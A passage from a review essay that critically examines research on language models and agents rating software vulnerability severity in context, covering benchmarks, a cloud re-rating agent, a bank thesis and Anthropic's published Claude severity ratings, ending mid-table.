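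Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, add a different kind of context. Their system, EAVA, uses language models to summarise the long code excerpts and screenshots in GitHub bug reports and to add a short description of the project's purpose. In one report, for example, the only information is that folder permissions change during synchronisation. Knowing that the program is a cloud storage client makes "network" the obvious attack vector.

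EAVA's F1 score for the severity category was 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier system. Without the description of the project, EAVA's score fell to 0.65, so the description helped only a little.

| Work | Context the models received | What the context concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Al Haddad and colleagues | Public data on the flaw, one sentence about the employer | The flaw and the organisation as a whole |
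| Jafarikhah and colleagues | The CVE description | The flaw |
| CoSA | Functions connected to the faulty one | The code |
| EAVA | Bug report, code excerpts, screenshots, the project's purpose | The code and its usual use |

None of this context describes a deployment, meaning a particular copy of the software on a particular machine. CoSA can find that a library accepts images from the internet, but it can't determine whether the shop's firewall blocks them. Jiang and colleagues leave analyzing deployment files and privilege boundaries outside the source code to future work.

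### Convincing evidence for a wrong rating

EAVA also explains each rating, and its training shows how easily a model can explain an answer it didn't work out. Pan and colleagues needed examples of the reasoning behind expert ratings, but no such collection existed, so they gave a language model the correct rating and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. The model produced 51,568 explanations. Two experts checked 400 and found 391 both factually grounded in the report and relevant to the rating.

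General-purpose models were much worse at finding the answers themselves. For example, one type of flaw lets an attacker plant a script on a website that then runs in visitors' browsers. Its CVSS scope is always "changed", because the damage goes beyond the website. Without worked examples, the best of three models rated the scope correctly in only 11 of 72 cases. When told that the answer was "changed", a model could point to the relevant evidence in the report. A model can therefore write an explanation that passes expert review even if it would have given the wrong rating on its own.

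EAVA has to write its reasoning before it gives a rating. A version that Pan and colleagues trained to answer directly had a severity F1 of 0.57, compared with EAVA's 0.67. This is evidence that reasoning improves the ratings on average, but not that a particular explanation determined a particular rating.

The researchers then asked eight security practitioners to rate 40 flaws on eight metrics while viewing EAVA's ratings and evidence. EAVA was right in 284 of the 320 cases, and the participants found its evidence useful in 275 of those. In the 36 cases where EAVA was wrong, they judged its evidence just as factual, but less relevant and less complete. EAVA had usually analysed the flaw accurately, then misapplied the CVSS criteria or offered evidence too general to support one rating over another.

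The participants chose the correct rating in only 12 of those 36 cases. Pan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers were unlikely to mislead the participants. That conclusion is generous, although in 18 of the other 24 cases the public information was insufficient or the official rating was doubtful. Excluding those 18 cases, the participants corrected 12 errors and missed 6. Nobody rated the same flaws without EAVA's evidence, so the study can't show whether the evidence helped participants catch the 12 errors or caused them to miss the 6.

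## Re-rating findings for a particular product or cloud account

In the studies described so far, language models rated flaws without access to the systems running the flawed software. Other researchers have let models inspect the product or cloud account that contains a flaw. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, used an agent to re-rate nearly 10,000 findings in companies' live cloud accounts. Most earlier systems had the simpler task of determining whether a flaw affects a product at all.

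### Reachability and the VEX statement

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, called dependencies. A scanner typically compares each dependency's name and version with a vulnerability database and reports a finding for every match. But the program may never use the flawed part. Suppose the shop's stock-control program uses an image library to shrink product photos, and the library has a flaw in its code for reading animated GIFs. If nothing in the program calls that code, it is unreachable, and an attacker can't exploit the flaw through the program. Reachability in this sense is separate from exposure, which is about who can connect to the machine.

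Tools can estimate reachability by mapping which functions call which others, and this can remove many findings. According to research that Goldberg and Engelberg review, fewer than 1% of the packages in Maven, a large collection of Java components, have a chain of calls leading to a vulnerable function in a dependency. In another study, such analysis removed 81% of the false alarms from a scanner for JavaScript packages.

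Reachable code isn't always exploitable, though. The stock-control program might read GIFs only after an administrator turns on an optional feature, or only from logged-in staff.

A manufacturer can publish its conclusion in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a standard notice of whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product. A "not affected" statement can include a reason, such as unreachable code. Software can read these statements, so a customer's scanner can drop the finding automatically.

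A VEX statement normally describes a product, not one customer's copy of it, so the same statement would apply to all three of the shop's machines.

### NVIDIA's container agent

In 2024, ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA described an early agent for this task in *LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*. The agent examines containers, which package a program with the other software it needs to run.

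When a scanner reports a CVE in a container, a language model writes a checklist of questions, such as which version of a library the container includes and whether the program processes data from untrusted people. An agent answers them using the container's list of components, its source code, its documentation and web searches. Other models then summarise the answers and choose a VEX category. The researchers had to give the agent a tool for comparing version numbers because the model had trouble working out that version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10.

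Security analysts labelled 35 CVEs in one container. In 75.7% of cases, the system agreed with them on whether the flaw was exploitable, and in 54.0% it agreed on the full category, including the reason. When it called a flaw exploitable, it was right 92.9% of the time, so at most two or three of its eight or nine errors were false alarms. In the rest, it dismissed flaws that the analysts considered exploitable.

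The analysts often disagreed with each other too, partly because they tolerated different amounts of risk. ZeMicheal and colleagues don't report how often the analysts disagreed, so it's hard to tell how much better the system could have done.

In a separate test with 45 CVEs, the researchers changed the package versions in the container's records and checked whether the agent noticed. This is similar to removing the deployment key from the shop's build server, but comparing version numbers requires much less judgment than tracing what a key gives access to.

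### How well newer agents judge whether a flaw applies

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger agents on a similar task. Each agent received a complete software project and the CVE identifier of a flaw in one of its dependencies. It had to look up the flaw, find where the project used the dependency, and decide whether the flaw affected the project. The benchmark has 75 cases from 35 open-source projects, and the median project has about 273,000 lines of code.

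Five people with experience in software engineering and security supplied the correct answers, taking about 30 minutes per case. All five independently labelled the same 15 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.667, where 1 is perfect. They discussed their disagreements and settled on common criteria before labelling the rest.

The flaw affected the project in only 22 of the 75 cases, so always answering "not affected" would be right 70.7% of the time.

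| Method | Correct on affected or not | Affected projects found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| Trivy, a common scanner | 38.7% | 59.1% |
| OSV-Scanner, another scanner | 33.3% | 77.3% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate. On average, GPT-5.5 missed about six of the 22 affected projects, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer than three but raised more false alarms. For an organisation that uses an agent to discard findings, missed projects probably matter more than overall accuracy.

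Both agents did worse when they also had to give the correct reason. GPT-5.5 got 78.2% of the categories right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.4%. Some of these errors are debatable. In five cases, GPT-5.5 answered that the flaw required a particular configuration when the answer key had "code not reachable". Shi and colleagues reviewed these five cases and found that the evidence supported both reasons in four of them.

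Reachability tools were still less accurate than the agents. On the 30 cases in the Go programming language, adding reachability analysis to OSV-Scanner raised its accuracy from 26.7% to 46.7%. Such tools can find a chain of calls without establishing whether the conditions for it ever hold, while a language model can also read the settings and documentation.

The benchmark covers 67 CVEs in 75 cases, so most CVEs appear only once. A correct answer could therefore depend on the flaw, the project or both. The agents judged each project under its documented or default settings, because the researchers had no information about how any company deployed it.

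### Learning from a manufacturer's past decisions

Security experts at Siemens Healthineers, a medical device maker, judge how flaws in other companies' components affect about 1,700 products. This could require about 1.7 million evaluations a month. The experts averaged 194 seconds per evaluation in a sample of 7,000, so doing all 1.7 million would take more than 90,000 hours.

In *CVE-LLM*, Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the company's past evaluations. The model receives a description of the product, the component supplier's notice about the flaw, the components that appear in both, and the published CVSS metrics. It then states whether the flaw affects the product, gives a reason, drafts comments for colleagues and customers, and fills in the CVSS environmental metrics.

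The company's own experts supplied the correct answers. On 44,000 test evaluations, the deployed system scored an F1 of 0.94 for whether the product was affected and 0.98 for the environmental metrics. On 10,000 evaluations after deployment, the scores were 0.86 and 0.98. Llama 3, a general model that could look up relevant records but had no special training, scored 0.25 and 0.13. A score of 0.25 on a yes-or-no question is worse than random guessing, so Llama 3 may have had trouble with the required format.

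The same notice often applies to many products. At the time of writing, the company had about 208,000 evaluations of 11,000 notices, or about 19 per notice. These evaluations could have provided a good test of whether the model changes its answer when the product changes, but the researchers split them at random into training and test sets. The model could therefore train on the experts' answer for one scanner and then be tested on the same notice for a similar scanner. For notices with similar attack conditions, the correct answers were mostly similar across products, so the model could have scored well by memorizing the usual answer.

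The results after deployment are better evidence because they cover new notices and products. But the company's experts could fill in their evaluations automatically with the model's suggestions and then revise them. An expert in a hurry may accept a plausible suggestion, which would then count as correct.

It is also unclear how much information the model had about each product. In one training example, the expert played down a flaw because the device had password protection, an encrypted database, firewall rules and a list of permitted programs. If the product's description omitted such controls, the model could have learned about them only from earlier evaluations. Experienced analysts also rely on such memory, but it becomes misleading when someone removes a control without updating the records.

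Some environmental metrics reflect asset value, but Ghosh and colleagues report a single score of 0.98 for all the environmental metrics together. They also note that the model did poorly on the rarer answers. The score therefore doesn't show that the model can tell a vital system from an unimportant one.

### Matching experts' scores for specific products

In some tests, the model gives a flaw a new severity score instead of deciding whether it applies. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) built one such test for *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* from CVEs published in 2025, which their models were unlikely to have seen in training. They paired each CVE with specific products and services it affected, and security experts assigned new CVSS scores for those products. For example, a flaw with a high general score might deserve a lower one in a product that runs with few privileges.

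The models had to match the experts' scores. To grade each model, the researchers averaged the distances between its scores and the experts', divided the average by 10 and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect model would get 1. An answer without a usable score counted as an error of 10 points, the worst possible. The researchers don't say how many CVEs or products the benchmark contains.

The researchers, who all work at IBM, compared general models with CyberPal 2.0, IBM's own security-trained versions of models from the same families.

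| Starting model | General version | Security-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.740 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.738 | 0.834 |

Five security models from other developers scored between 0.635 and 0.823. The best result, 0.834, corresponds to an average error of 1.66 points on the CVSS scale, which can easily move a flaw from high to medium.

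Part of the improvement may come from better formatting. If Qwen3-14B had been as accurate as its trained version but had failed to give a usable score in 11% of its answers, the penalty for those answers would explain the whole gap. Levi and colleagues don't report how many answers were unusable.

The results also lack a crucial comparison with a program that ignores the product and repeats the published score. Suppose the experts gave the shop's payment server 9.8, the build server 9.7 because of its deployment key, and the laboratory machine 6.6. A program that answered 9.8 each time would be wrong by 0, 0.1 and 3.2 points, an average of 1.1, and would score 0.89. That is higher than any of the models' results, even though the program would use no information about the machines. Such a program may do less well on the real benchmark, depending on how far its experts moved the scores.

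The four trained models differ fivefold in size but all scored between 0.830 and 0.834, which is suspicious. They may all have stayed close to the published score, or they may have made similar errors because the product descriptions lacked the same facts. Comparing each model's answers for several products affected by the same CVE would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the cloud agent investigates

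A company that rents servers, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages them through a cloud account. Cloud security platforms check each resource in the account against a list of rules and raise a finding when a resource breaks one. Many findings concern risky settings, and others concern known software vulnerabilities. The platforms' makers set each rule's severity in advance. In the environments that Goldberg and Engelberg examined, which had 99,073 findings from 599 rules, all findings from the same rule had the same severity. Like a CVSS base score, this severity describes the problem in general.

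Both researchers work for Sola Security, which has a commercial interest in showing that other vendors' ratings need correction. The system they tested builds on their own earlier work.

For each finding, their agent receives the rule's description and severity. It then proposes a way that an attacker could exploit the problem and looks for facts that would support or undermine the idea. The facts come from three places:

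- **The resource itself**, including its settings, what it is attached to and whether it is running.
- **Its neighbours** in a graph of the account, such as the load balancers that pass traffic to a server.
- **Other security products**, such as a scanner that has found a serious vulnerability on the same server.

The agent revises its idea of the attack as it learns more, and continues until it reaches a conclusion or uses up its budget. It can also read its earlier verdicts on similar findings and notes from the organisation. If the organisation writes in a note that a firewall protects a service, the agent has to check this in the data. If the organisation has formally accepted a risk, the agent applies that decision without checking it.

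A fact counts only if it appears in the data and affects the attack in question. For example, encrypting stored files doesn't protect a folder that anyone can read, because readers receive the decrypted files. A search that finds nothing doesn't count as evidence of safety, since the account's tools may not have collected the relevant data.

### When a rating goes up or down

The agent changes the rating according to fixed rules.

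| What the agent finds | New rating |
|---|---|
| A fact that removes the danger entirely | Low or informational |
| A fact that removes part of the danger | One level lower |
| Evidence that the problem is worse than usual, and no control that would block the attack | One level higher |
| Neither, or the budget runs out | Unchanged |

In one of the researchers' examples, firewall rules accepted connections from any address to a port meant for administrators. The platform rated this high severity. The agent found that the rules protected only internal load balancers. Attackers on the internet could not get through, but someone inside the network still could, so the agent lowered the rating to medium.

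In another example, a service included a vulnerable package, but the company wasn't running the service. The agent again rated the finding medium, because someone could start the service later. In a different environment, where the software was running and in use, the agent raised a finding from the same rule to critical.

The agent can lower a rating on the basis of one relevant fact, but to raise one it needs positive evidence and must explicitly search for protective controls. This policy should limit false alarms, but it probably also makes real dangers easier to dismiss than to discover. If the shop's machines were in a cloud account and each had a high rating, the agent would probably raise the payment server to critical and lower the laboratory machine to low. It could also wrongly lower the build server to medium as soon as it saw that outsiders can't reach it. To avoid that mistake,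 it would have to find the deployment key and recognise what the key opens.

### Results without an answer key

Goldberg and Engelberg ran the agent on 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had rated high in the production environments of eight organisations. The agent lowered the ratings of 58.5% of them, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. For 4,772 of the changed ratings, the fact that decided the rating could be checked by querying the cloud provider directly. They sorted these ratings into six patterns.

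| Deciding fact | Share | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is attached to nothing or otherwise unused | 32.3% | Lower |
| Nobody can reach it from the internet | 25.4% | Lower |
| It is exposed to the public in practice | 19.4% | Higher |
| No running service is behind it | 12.4% | Lower |
| Only specific sources can connect | 7.5% | Lower |
| A setting for the whole account blocks the danger | 3.0% | Lower |

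The ratings depended on more than the rule. For 62 of the 138 rules, the agent raised the ratings of some findings and lowered those of others, and for 57 of these rules it did both within a single environment. This is a much stronger response to local facts than Al Haddad and colleagues saw when they changed one sentence about a model's employer.

But a fairly simple program could respond in much the same way, by raising a finding's rating if the resource was running and open to the internet and lowering it otherwise. The researchers don't compare the agent with such a program. None of the six patterns concerns what an attacker could reach from the resource, which matters most for the shop's build server, though the agent may have considered this in some cases.

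The researchers had no correct ratings to compare against, so they checked whether the facts behind the agent's decisions were true, using read-only queries that bypassed the agent's own graph. The queries confirmed the deciding fact for 99.4% of the findings they could check. Counting every unchecked finding as wrong would lower the figure to 81.8%. These checks covered findings from only one of the two platforms.

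This is good evidence that the agent rarely invented or misread the facts it cited, but much weaker evidence that its ratings were right. A query can confirm that a load balancer is internal, but not that "medium" is the right rating, and it can't reveal an important fact the agent overlooked. If the agent lowered the build server's rating because outsiders can't reach it, the check would count that decision as confirmed.

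In 49.0% of the study's cases with a recorded investigation, the deciding fact came from outside the flagged resource. Neighbouring resources supplied it in 29.8% of cases and other security products in 19.2%. An agent that saw only the flagged resource would have lacked the deciding fact in about half of these cases.

These shares depend on labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which read the agent's investigation records. Two separate labeling runs agreed on the pattern for 91.2% of a sample, but runs of one model can share mistakes. The researchers didn't run the agent a second time, so we don't know how often it would change its ratings. They also had no records of later attacks and started only with findings rated high, so they couldn't tell how many dangerous findings were in the medium and low queues.

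### Commercial tools and published tests

Several companies sell tools for similar work. According to Goldberg and Engelberg, an agent from Wiz traces a finding through cloud resources, access policies and network connections, then recommends fixing or ignoring it and may suggest a new severity. Upwind's agent checks whether attackers could exploit a finding, using attack paths and data from running systems. CrowdStrike combines predicted exploitation with an estimate of each asset's importance. Microsoft Defender for Cloud ranks its recommendations by attack paths and risk factors in the customer's environment. A plugin for the open-source tool Prowler lets a coding agent order findings by how much an attacker could reach from each one.

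The researchers write that none of the commercial and open-source tools in their review has a published, reproducible evaluation of whether its new ratings are correct. Their sources for these tools are mostly company blogs and documentation, so they could have missed tests published elsewhere. The claim is plausible for the tools they list but would be too broad for the whole field. VEX-Bench has public code and data, although it tests whether a flaw applies, not how severe it is. NVIDIA published the code and accuracy of its agent, which the review doesn't mention. IBM's benchmark comes closest to a counterexample because experts rescored flaws for specific products. IBM has released a set of its benchmarks, but it is unclear from the paper whether the set includes this one.

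| Work | Source of the correct answers | Same flaw in several settings? | Asset value tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeMicheal and colleagues | Security analysts | No, the labelled CVEs came from one container | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Five annotators | Only for a few CVEs | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The manufacturer's experts | Yes, across products | Not separately |
| Levi and colleagues | Security experts | Apparently, across products | No, only technical conditions |
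| Goldberg and Engelberg | None for the ratings | Yes, the same rule across resources and environments | No, only technical conditions |

Goldberg and Engelberg's study doesn't meet the standard they apply to the other tools. Outsiders can't repeat it because it used private production accounts, and it can't show how often the agent was right because it had no correct ratings for comparison. An outside test would need an account that researchers could copy, with ratings from experts who knew each system's value and what an attacker could reach from it. Such a test could also show whether CrowdStrike's importance estimates or Prowler's ordering would rank the build server correctly.

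## An AI assistant working from a bank's asset records

Large organisations usually keep a database that lists each machine's owner, purpose and installed software. An AI agent that can query this database can look up some of the local facts that a CVE description leaves out. Meulien's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization* (2026), compared two ways of giving a language model access to such records at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

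### The records

The test used three files that the bank had exported from its own systems and partly masked:

- **Vulnerabilities:** five CVEs, with their severity, CVSS scores, available patches, the maturity of any attack code, and signs that an attack has happened.
- **Assets:** six servers, with each one's owner, support team, operating system, software, classification and environment, such as production or staging (a rehearsal copy of a live system). Each record also lists the CVEs that affect the server.
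- **Compliance:** one record per server, with a score for how well it follows the bank's security rules, the controls it fails, a risk level and a repair deadline.

To join the files, a program starts with a CVE and finds every server whose record lists it. It then uses each server's identifier to look up that server's compliance record. One CVE in the test affects a web server, a database server and a payment server, so the join returns three owners and three compliance records.

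Meulien counts exposure among the facts an analyst needs, but the thesis mentions no field in the files for who can connect to a server or which servers connect to each other. An analyst would have to infer exposure from the environment or from a failed control. Similar records for the online shop would show who owns the build server, but not that the build server holds a key to the payment server.

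### Fixed steps or a free agent

In the first design, a program sorts each question into one of three types and runs the queries for that type in a fixed order. It discards the fields that the question doesn't need and passes the rest to a language model, which writes the answer. The model has instructions to report missing information rather than invent it.

In the second design, the model is an agent. It receives the question and a list of tools, then decides which queries to run, in what order, and when to stop. Both designs used the same files, query tools and model. The model was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the bank had approved for offline use.

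Fixed steps help a bank because they keep the model from skipping an owner lookup and let an auditor see which records went into an answer. But a fixed sequence retrieves only what its designer thought of. If the shop recorded its deployment keys in a separate file, the fixed sequence would miss that file until somebody added a step for it, while an agent with access to the file might check it unprompted. Meulien likewise allows for agents in investigations where nobody knows the right sources in advance.

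### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 14 questions. A program scored each answer by looking for expected names and terms:

Score = 0.35 × share of expected servers + 0.35 × share of expected owners + 0.30 × share of expected supporting fields

| Task | Questions | Typical request | Fixed steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual asset triage | 6 | Find the affected servers, their owners and their compliance status | 96.2% | 77.7% |
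| Risk justification | 4 | Say whether a severity rating suits a particular server | 100% | 100% |
| Remediation guidance | 4 | Draft a search for signs of attack and a summary for the repair team | 100% | 98.5% |
| All | 14 | | 98.4% | 90.0% |

The agent named every expected server on all 14 questions, while the fixed steps missed one server on one question. The agent lost its points on owners and supporting fields, and two questions account for about four fifths of the overall gap. One of them asked for a full health report on the payment server. The agent named the server but left out its owner and three of the four expected fields, so it scored about 42% (0.35 for the server, 0 for the owner and 0.075 for the fields).

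### How the noise model produced the gap

All of these scores come from runs in which Meulien deliberately introduced errors. Without them, both designs scored 100%.

The errors were random. At each point where something could go wrong, the program introduced an error with a set probability, and the probabilities were higher for the agent:

| Error | Fixed steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a required query | 6% | 22% |
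| Lose a server from the results | 10% | 18% |
| Send a query with a wrong value | 4% | 12% |
| Add a made-up line to the answer | 5% | 15% |
| Run an unnecessary query | 2% | 25% |
| Leave out an expected field | 8% | 14% |

Meulien chose these rates rather than measuring them, reasoning that an agent planning its own queries has more opportunities to make mistakes. This is plausible, but it is the main thing a comparison of the two designs should check. Giving the agent higher error rates made a lower score very likely before the test began.

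Meulien also repeated the test with all the rates halved and with all of them raised by half, using five sets of random numbers each time. These runs allow a fairer comparison between the agent at half its usual rates and the fixed steps at one and a half times theirs. At these settings, the agent skips 11% of required queries and loses a server 9% of the time, while the fixed steps skip 9% of queries and lose a server 15% of the time. Both designs then have the same rates for wrong values and made-up lines.

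Under those conditions, the agent scored 92.7% and the fixed steps 93.5%. The gap was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 9.1 when both designs had their usual rates in the same set of runs. Individual scores varied so much that the smaller gap could easily be chance. The match isn't exact, because the fixed steps still lost more servers and fields while the agent skipped more queries. Even so, nearly all of the reported advantage seems to come from the assumed error rates.

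The agent found every expected item when nobody introduced errors, so its missing owners and fields came from the noise model. But the thesis describes the agent skipping steps and inventing owners as if it made these errors without the noise. Counting the mistakes the agent makes by itself, on a much larger set of records, would give better evidence for or against fixed steps.

The cost estimates have a similar weakness. Meulien projects that correcting the agent's answers would cost a medium-sized security team $365,000 a year, compared with $29,200 for the fixed steps. Meulien assumes that people have to correct 5% of the agent's answers and 0.4% of the fixed steps' answers, at $20 per correction.

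The agent also used 29% more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. But in both designs, the ratio of tokens read to tokens written is exactly 5 to 3, and every task's total is a multiple of 80. Real usage is unlikely to be this regular, so the figures seem to have been calculated from a fixed allowance per step.

### What the scoring rule rewards

Finding the right servers and owners accounts for 70% of every score, and the rule as Meulien describes it has no penalty for extra names. An answer that listed all six servers and their owners would therefore get at least 70% on every question. The rule doesn't penalize made-up lines either, although Meulien rightly considers an invented owner more dangerous than a missing one.

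The four risk justification questions come closest to testing judgment. One is whether the bank should escalate a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 on a machine that is "only a staging server". The expected answer is to downgrade it. That verdict is one of three supporting fields and counts for 10% of the score, so an answer that gets only the verdict wrong would still receive 90%.

The model may not have chosen the lower priority itself. One of the query tools combines a flaw's severity with the server's records to support the new priority, and in the fixed design, ordinary code performs this step. The model could then get full marks by explaining a result it was given. The question's wording also reveals the reason for the downgrade.

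According to another question, this flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to other systems. The danger therefore depends largely on what the staging server can reach. The expected answer may be correct, but no one could confirm it from the listed records. A system that always lowered the rating for staging servers would get this question right.

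The bank's data includes a possible counterpart to the build server. The only server with a critical risk level is called dev-ci-eu-01, and "ci" commonly stands for continuous integration, the automated building and testing of software. The benchmark asks which servers have a critical risk level and who owns them, so a system can answer by copying the rating and looking up the owner, without working out why a development machine might deserve a higher rating than the payment server.

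None of the 14 questions asks which of two flaws or servers the bank should deal with first. The CVE found on three servers would have suited such a question, but the only question that asks for a justification of the CVE's rating is about the payment server. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can collect local facts, which contextual judgment requires, but hardly tests whether it can weigh them. Both designs collected the facts perfectly on six servers with clean records.

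The thesis's software logs every query, the records it returned and the facts the model received, which would be useful in a harder test. If a system ranked the build server too low, a tester could check the log to see whether the system never found the deployment key or found it but did not factor it into the ranking.

### Two systems that produce rankings

*Agentic VM* and *POLAR* go further than the bank's assistant in one respect, because both put flaws in order.

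In *Agentic VM*, Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divide the work among six components they call agents, although some are ordinary programs. The system reads reports from vulnerability scanners and checks whether each flaw is relevant to the project, using asset records where they are available. It then discards flaws with a CVSS score below 7.0 and sorts the rest into the standard severity bands. Asset value and exposure don't affect the ranking. The system shows analysts evidence of exploitation but doesn't use it to rank flaws.

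The main result is a 98% reduction in alerts for a sample train-booking application, from 3,983 findings to 82. Merging duplicates accounted for most of the reduction, leaving 155 different CVEs, and the severity threshold removed another 73. Merging makes a long list readable, but it can hide local differences. If the system merged the shop's three findings, they would become one entry with a score of 9.8, and the order of the three machines would be lost.

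Arifin and colleagues compared the system's output with a set of "ground-truth triage decisions" for a sample online shop and found an accuracy of about 30%. They don't say who made those decisions, and they advise readers to use the figure only to compare versions of the system. Even that is difficult, because three versions that put nine, nine and six flaws in the priority queue all had the same accuracy, 28.68%. The measure therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which flaws the system chose.

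*POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a flaw in Jenkins, a program for building software, that let attackers read files on the server without logging in. According to the paper, the risk varied with each company's plug-ins and settings.

The system uses a language model to extract threats from public reports, rate their CVSS metrics and estimate the chance of exploitation within 30 days. The model then compares threats in groups and ranks the fixes. The design allows it to consider how important an organisation's assets are, but the tests used only public sources, such as security advisories and exploit collections, and no company's asset records.

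With GPT-5, the system's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.783 against the reference order, compared with 0.452 for GPT-5 alone. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order as the reference minus the share in the opposite order. If there were no ties, the system matched the reference order on about 89% of pairs, and GPT-5 alone on 73%.

This is a large improvement, but the main text doesn't explain who decided the correct order. The reference answers for the earlier stages come from public sources, including the National Vulnerability Database for severity and EPSS for exploitation. If the correct order also came from public sources, a perfect score would show only that the system can reproduce a general ranking.

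### Stale and contradictory records

Giving an agent better access to company records can also introduce errors. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) warns that corporate documents are often out of date, contradictory or incomplete. An agent might find an old network diagram and confidently describe a secure route that no longer exists.

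The bank test covers only errors in how a system handles correct records, not errors in the records themselves. Meulien leaves outdated owners, conflicting classifications and duplicate assets to future work. The instruction to report missing information wouldn't help much, because an outdated entry isn't missing. Checking that the answer matches the retrieved records wouldn't help either, because an answer that repeated a wrong record would pass.

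A sample formula in Czarniak's guide shows how much damage one wrong record can do. It rates severity, asset context and threat from 0 to 100 and combines them:

Risk = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset context + 0.40 × threat

Severity is the CVSS base score times 10. Asset context is 100 for a machine that faces the internet and holds customer data, and 25 for an internal machine with no sensitive data. Threat is 75 if demonstration code for an attack exists. With such code available for the shop's flaw, the payment server scores 19.6 + 40 + 30 = 89.6.

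If the payment server's record still listed it as an internal test machine, it would score 59.6. The outdated entry would lower its score by 30 points, more than the 20-point difference between the least and most severe possible flaws. With accurate records, the build server and the laboratory machine would also score 59.6, unless somebody had recorded the deployment key as sensitive data.

One of Czarniak's remedies is to correct the asset database with live data from tools that continuously scan networks and cloud accounts. This should work well for facts a scanner can observe, such as whether a machine is running or faces the internet. Goldberg and Engelberg's cloud agent similarly checked an organisation's notes about firewalls against the account's actual settings. Scans are less useful for finding out who is responsible for a server or how much the business would lose without it.

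The other remedy is threat modelling led by people, who work out what a system does, what it trusts and where an attacker could enter. Czarniak recommends doing this before and after a system is built. A person might notice that a small service can read far more of a database than it needs and ask why. Asking the same about the shop's build server would lead them to the deployment key. Mandiant sells threat modelling, so it has an interest in recommending it. The guide also reports no test of how many stale records either remedy catches. A written threat model can itself go out of date, which is one reason to let users edit it, as OpenAI's Codex Security does.

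## Anthropic's severity ratings compared with those of maintainers

Company records describe an organisation's own systems but rarely explain what each program is designed to trust. The program's maintainers, who run the software project and fix reported vulnerabilities, usually know this best. Anthropic has published its Claude models' severity ratings for thousands of new flaws, along with some ratings from outside reviewers and maintainers. Comparing them shows how a rating changes when someone who knows the software looks at the same flaw.

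### From a finding to three ratings

Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the early set-up. The model received a program, its source code and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the bug was real and interesting, so that Anthropic could drop minor problems that affect very few users.

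Six outside security firms review some of the findings. They reproduce each bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them.

A finding can therefore have up to three ratings, each on a four-level scale from low to critical. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude assigns the first when it analyses the flaw, before any outside review. An outside firm assigns the second if it reviews the finding. The maintainer assigns the third, usually in a published security advisory, but many findings have no maintainer rating. A public ledger shows the ratings once Anthropic has sent the report. It also contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the sealed details, including Claude's rating.

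Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. "Real" includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack.

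### Agreement from April to November

By April, expert contractors had checked 198 of Claude's reports. Carlini and colleagues write that the contractors gave the same severity level as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The reports weren't a random sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe bugs for review first. If Claude had rated most of the 198 as high, a contractor who rated every bug high would also have agreed with Claude in most cases.

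The April figure also left out how often Claude had wrongly flagged sound code, an omission that Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticised. Anthropic supplied some of this information in May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its wider security programme. The sample was 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. They apparently rated the other 493 real flaws medium or low.

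Echo, a software supply chain company, looked at 27 findings from the May data that had CVE identifiers. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), Claude rated eight of them critical, 15 high and four medium. Maintainers and independent scorers rated 16 high, eight medium, two low and only one critical, which was among Claude's eight. Claude's rating was higher than theirs for 13 flaws, lower for one and the same for the other 13.

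In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers for all the ledger entries that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity doesn't give the number of flaws, but the 40-point gap means that maintainers lowered at least two in five of them from high or critical to medium or low.

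Anthropic published a much larger comparison in November, covering 1,868 findings on the ledger that outside firms had reviewed:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
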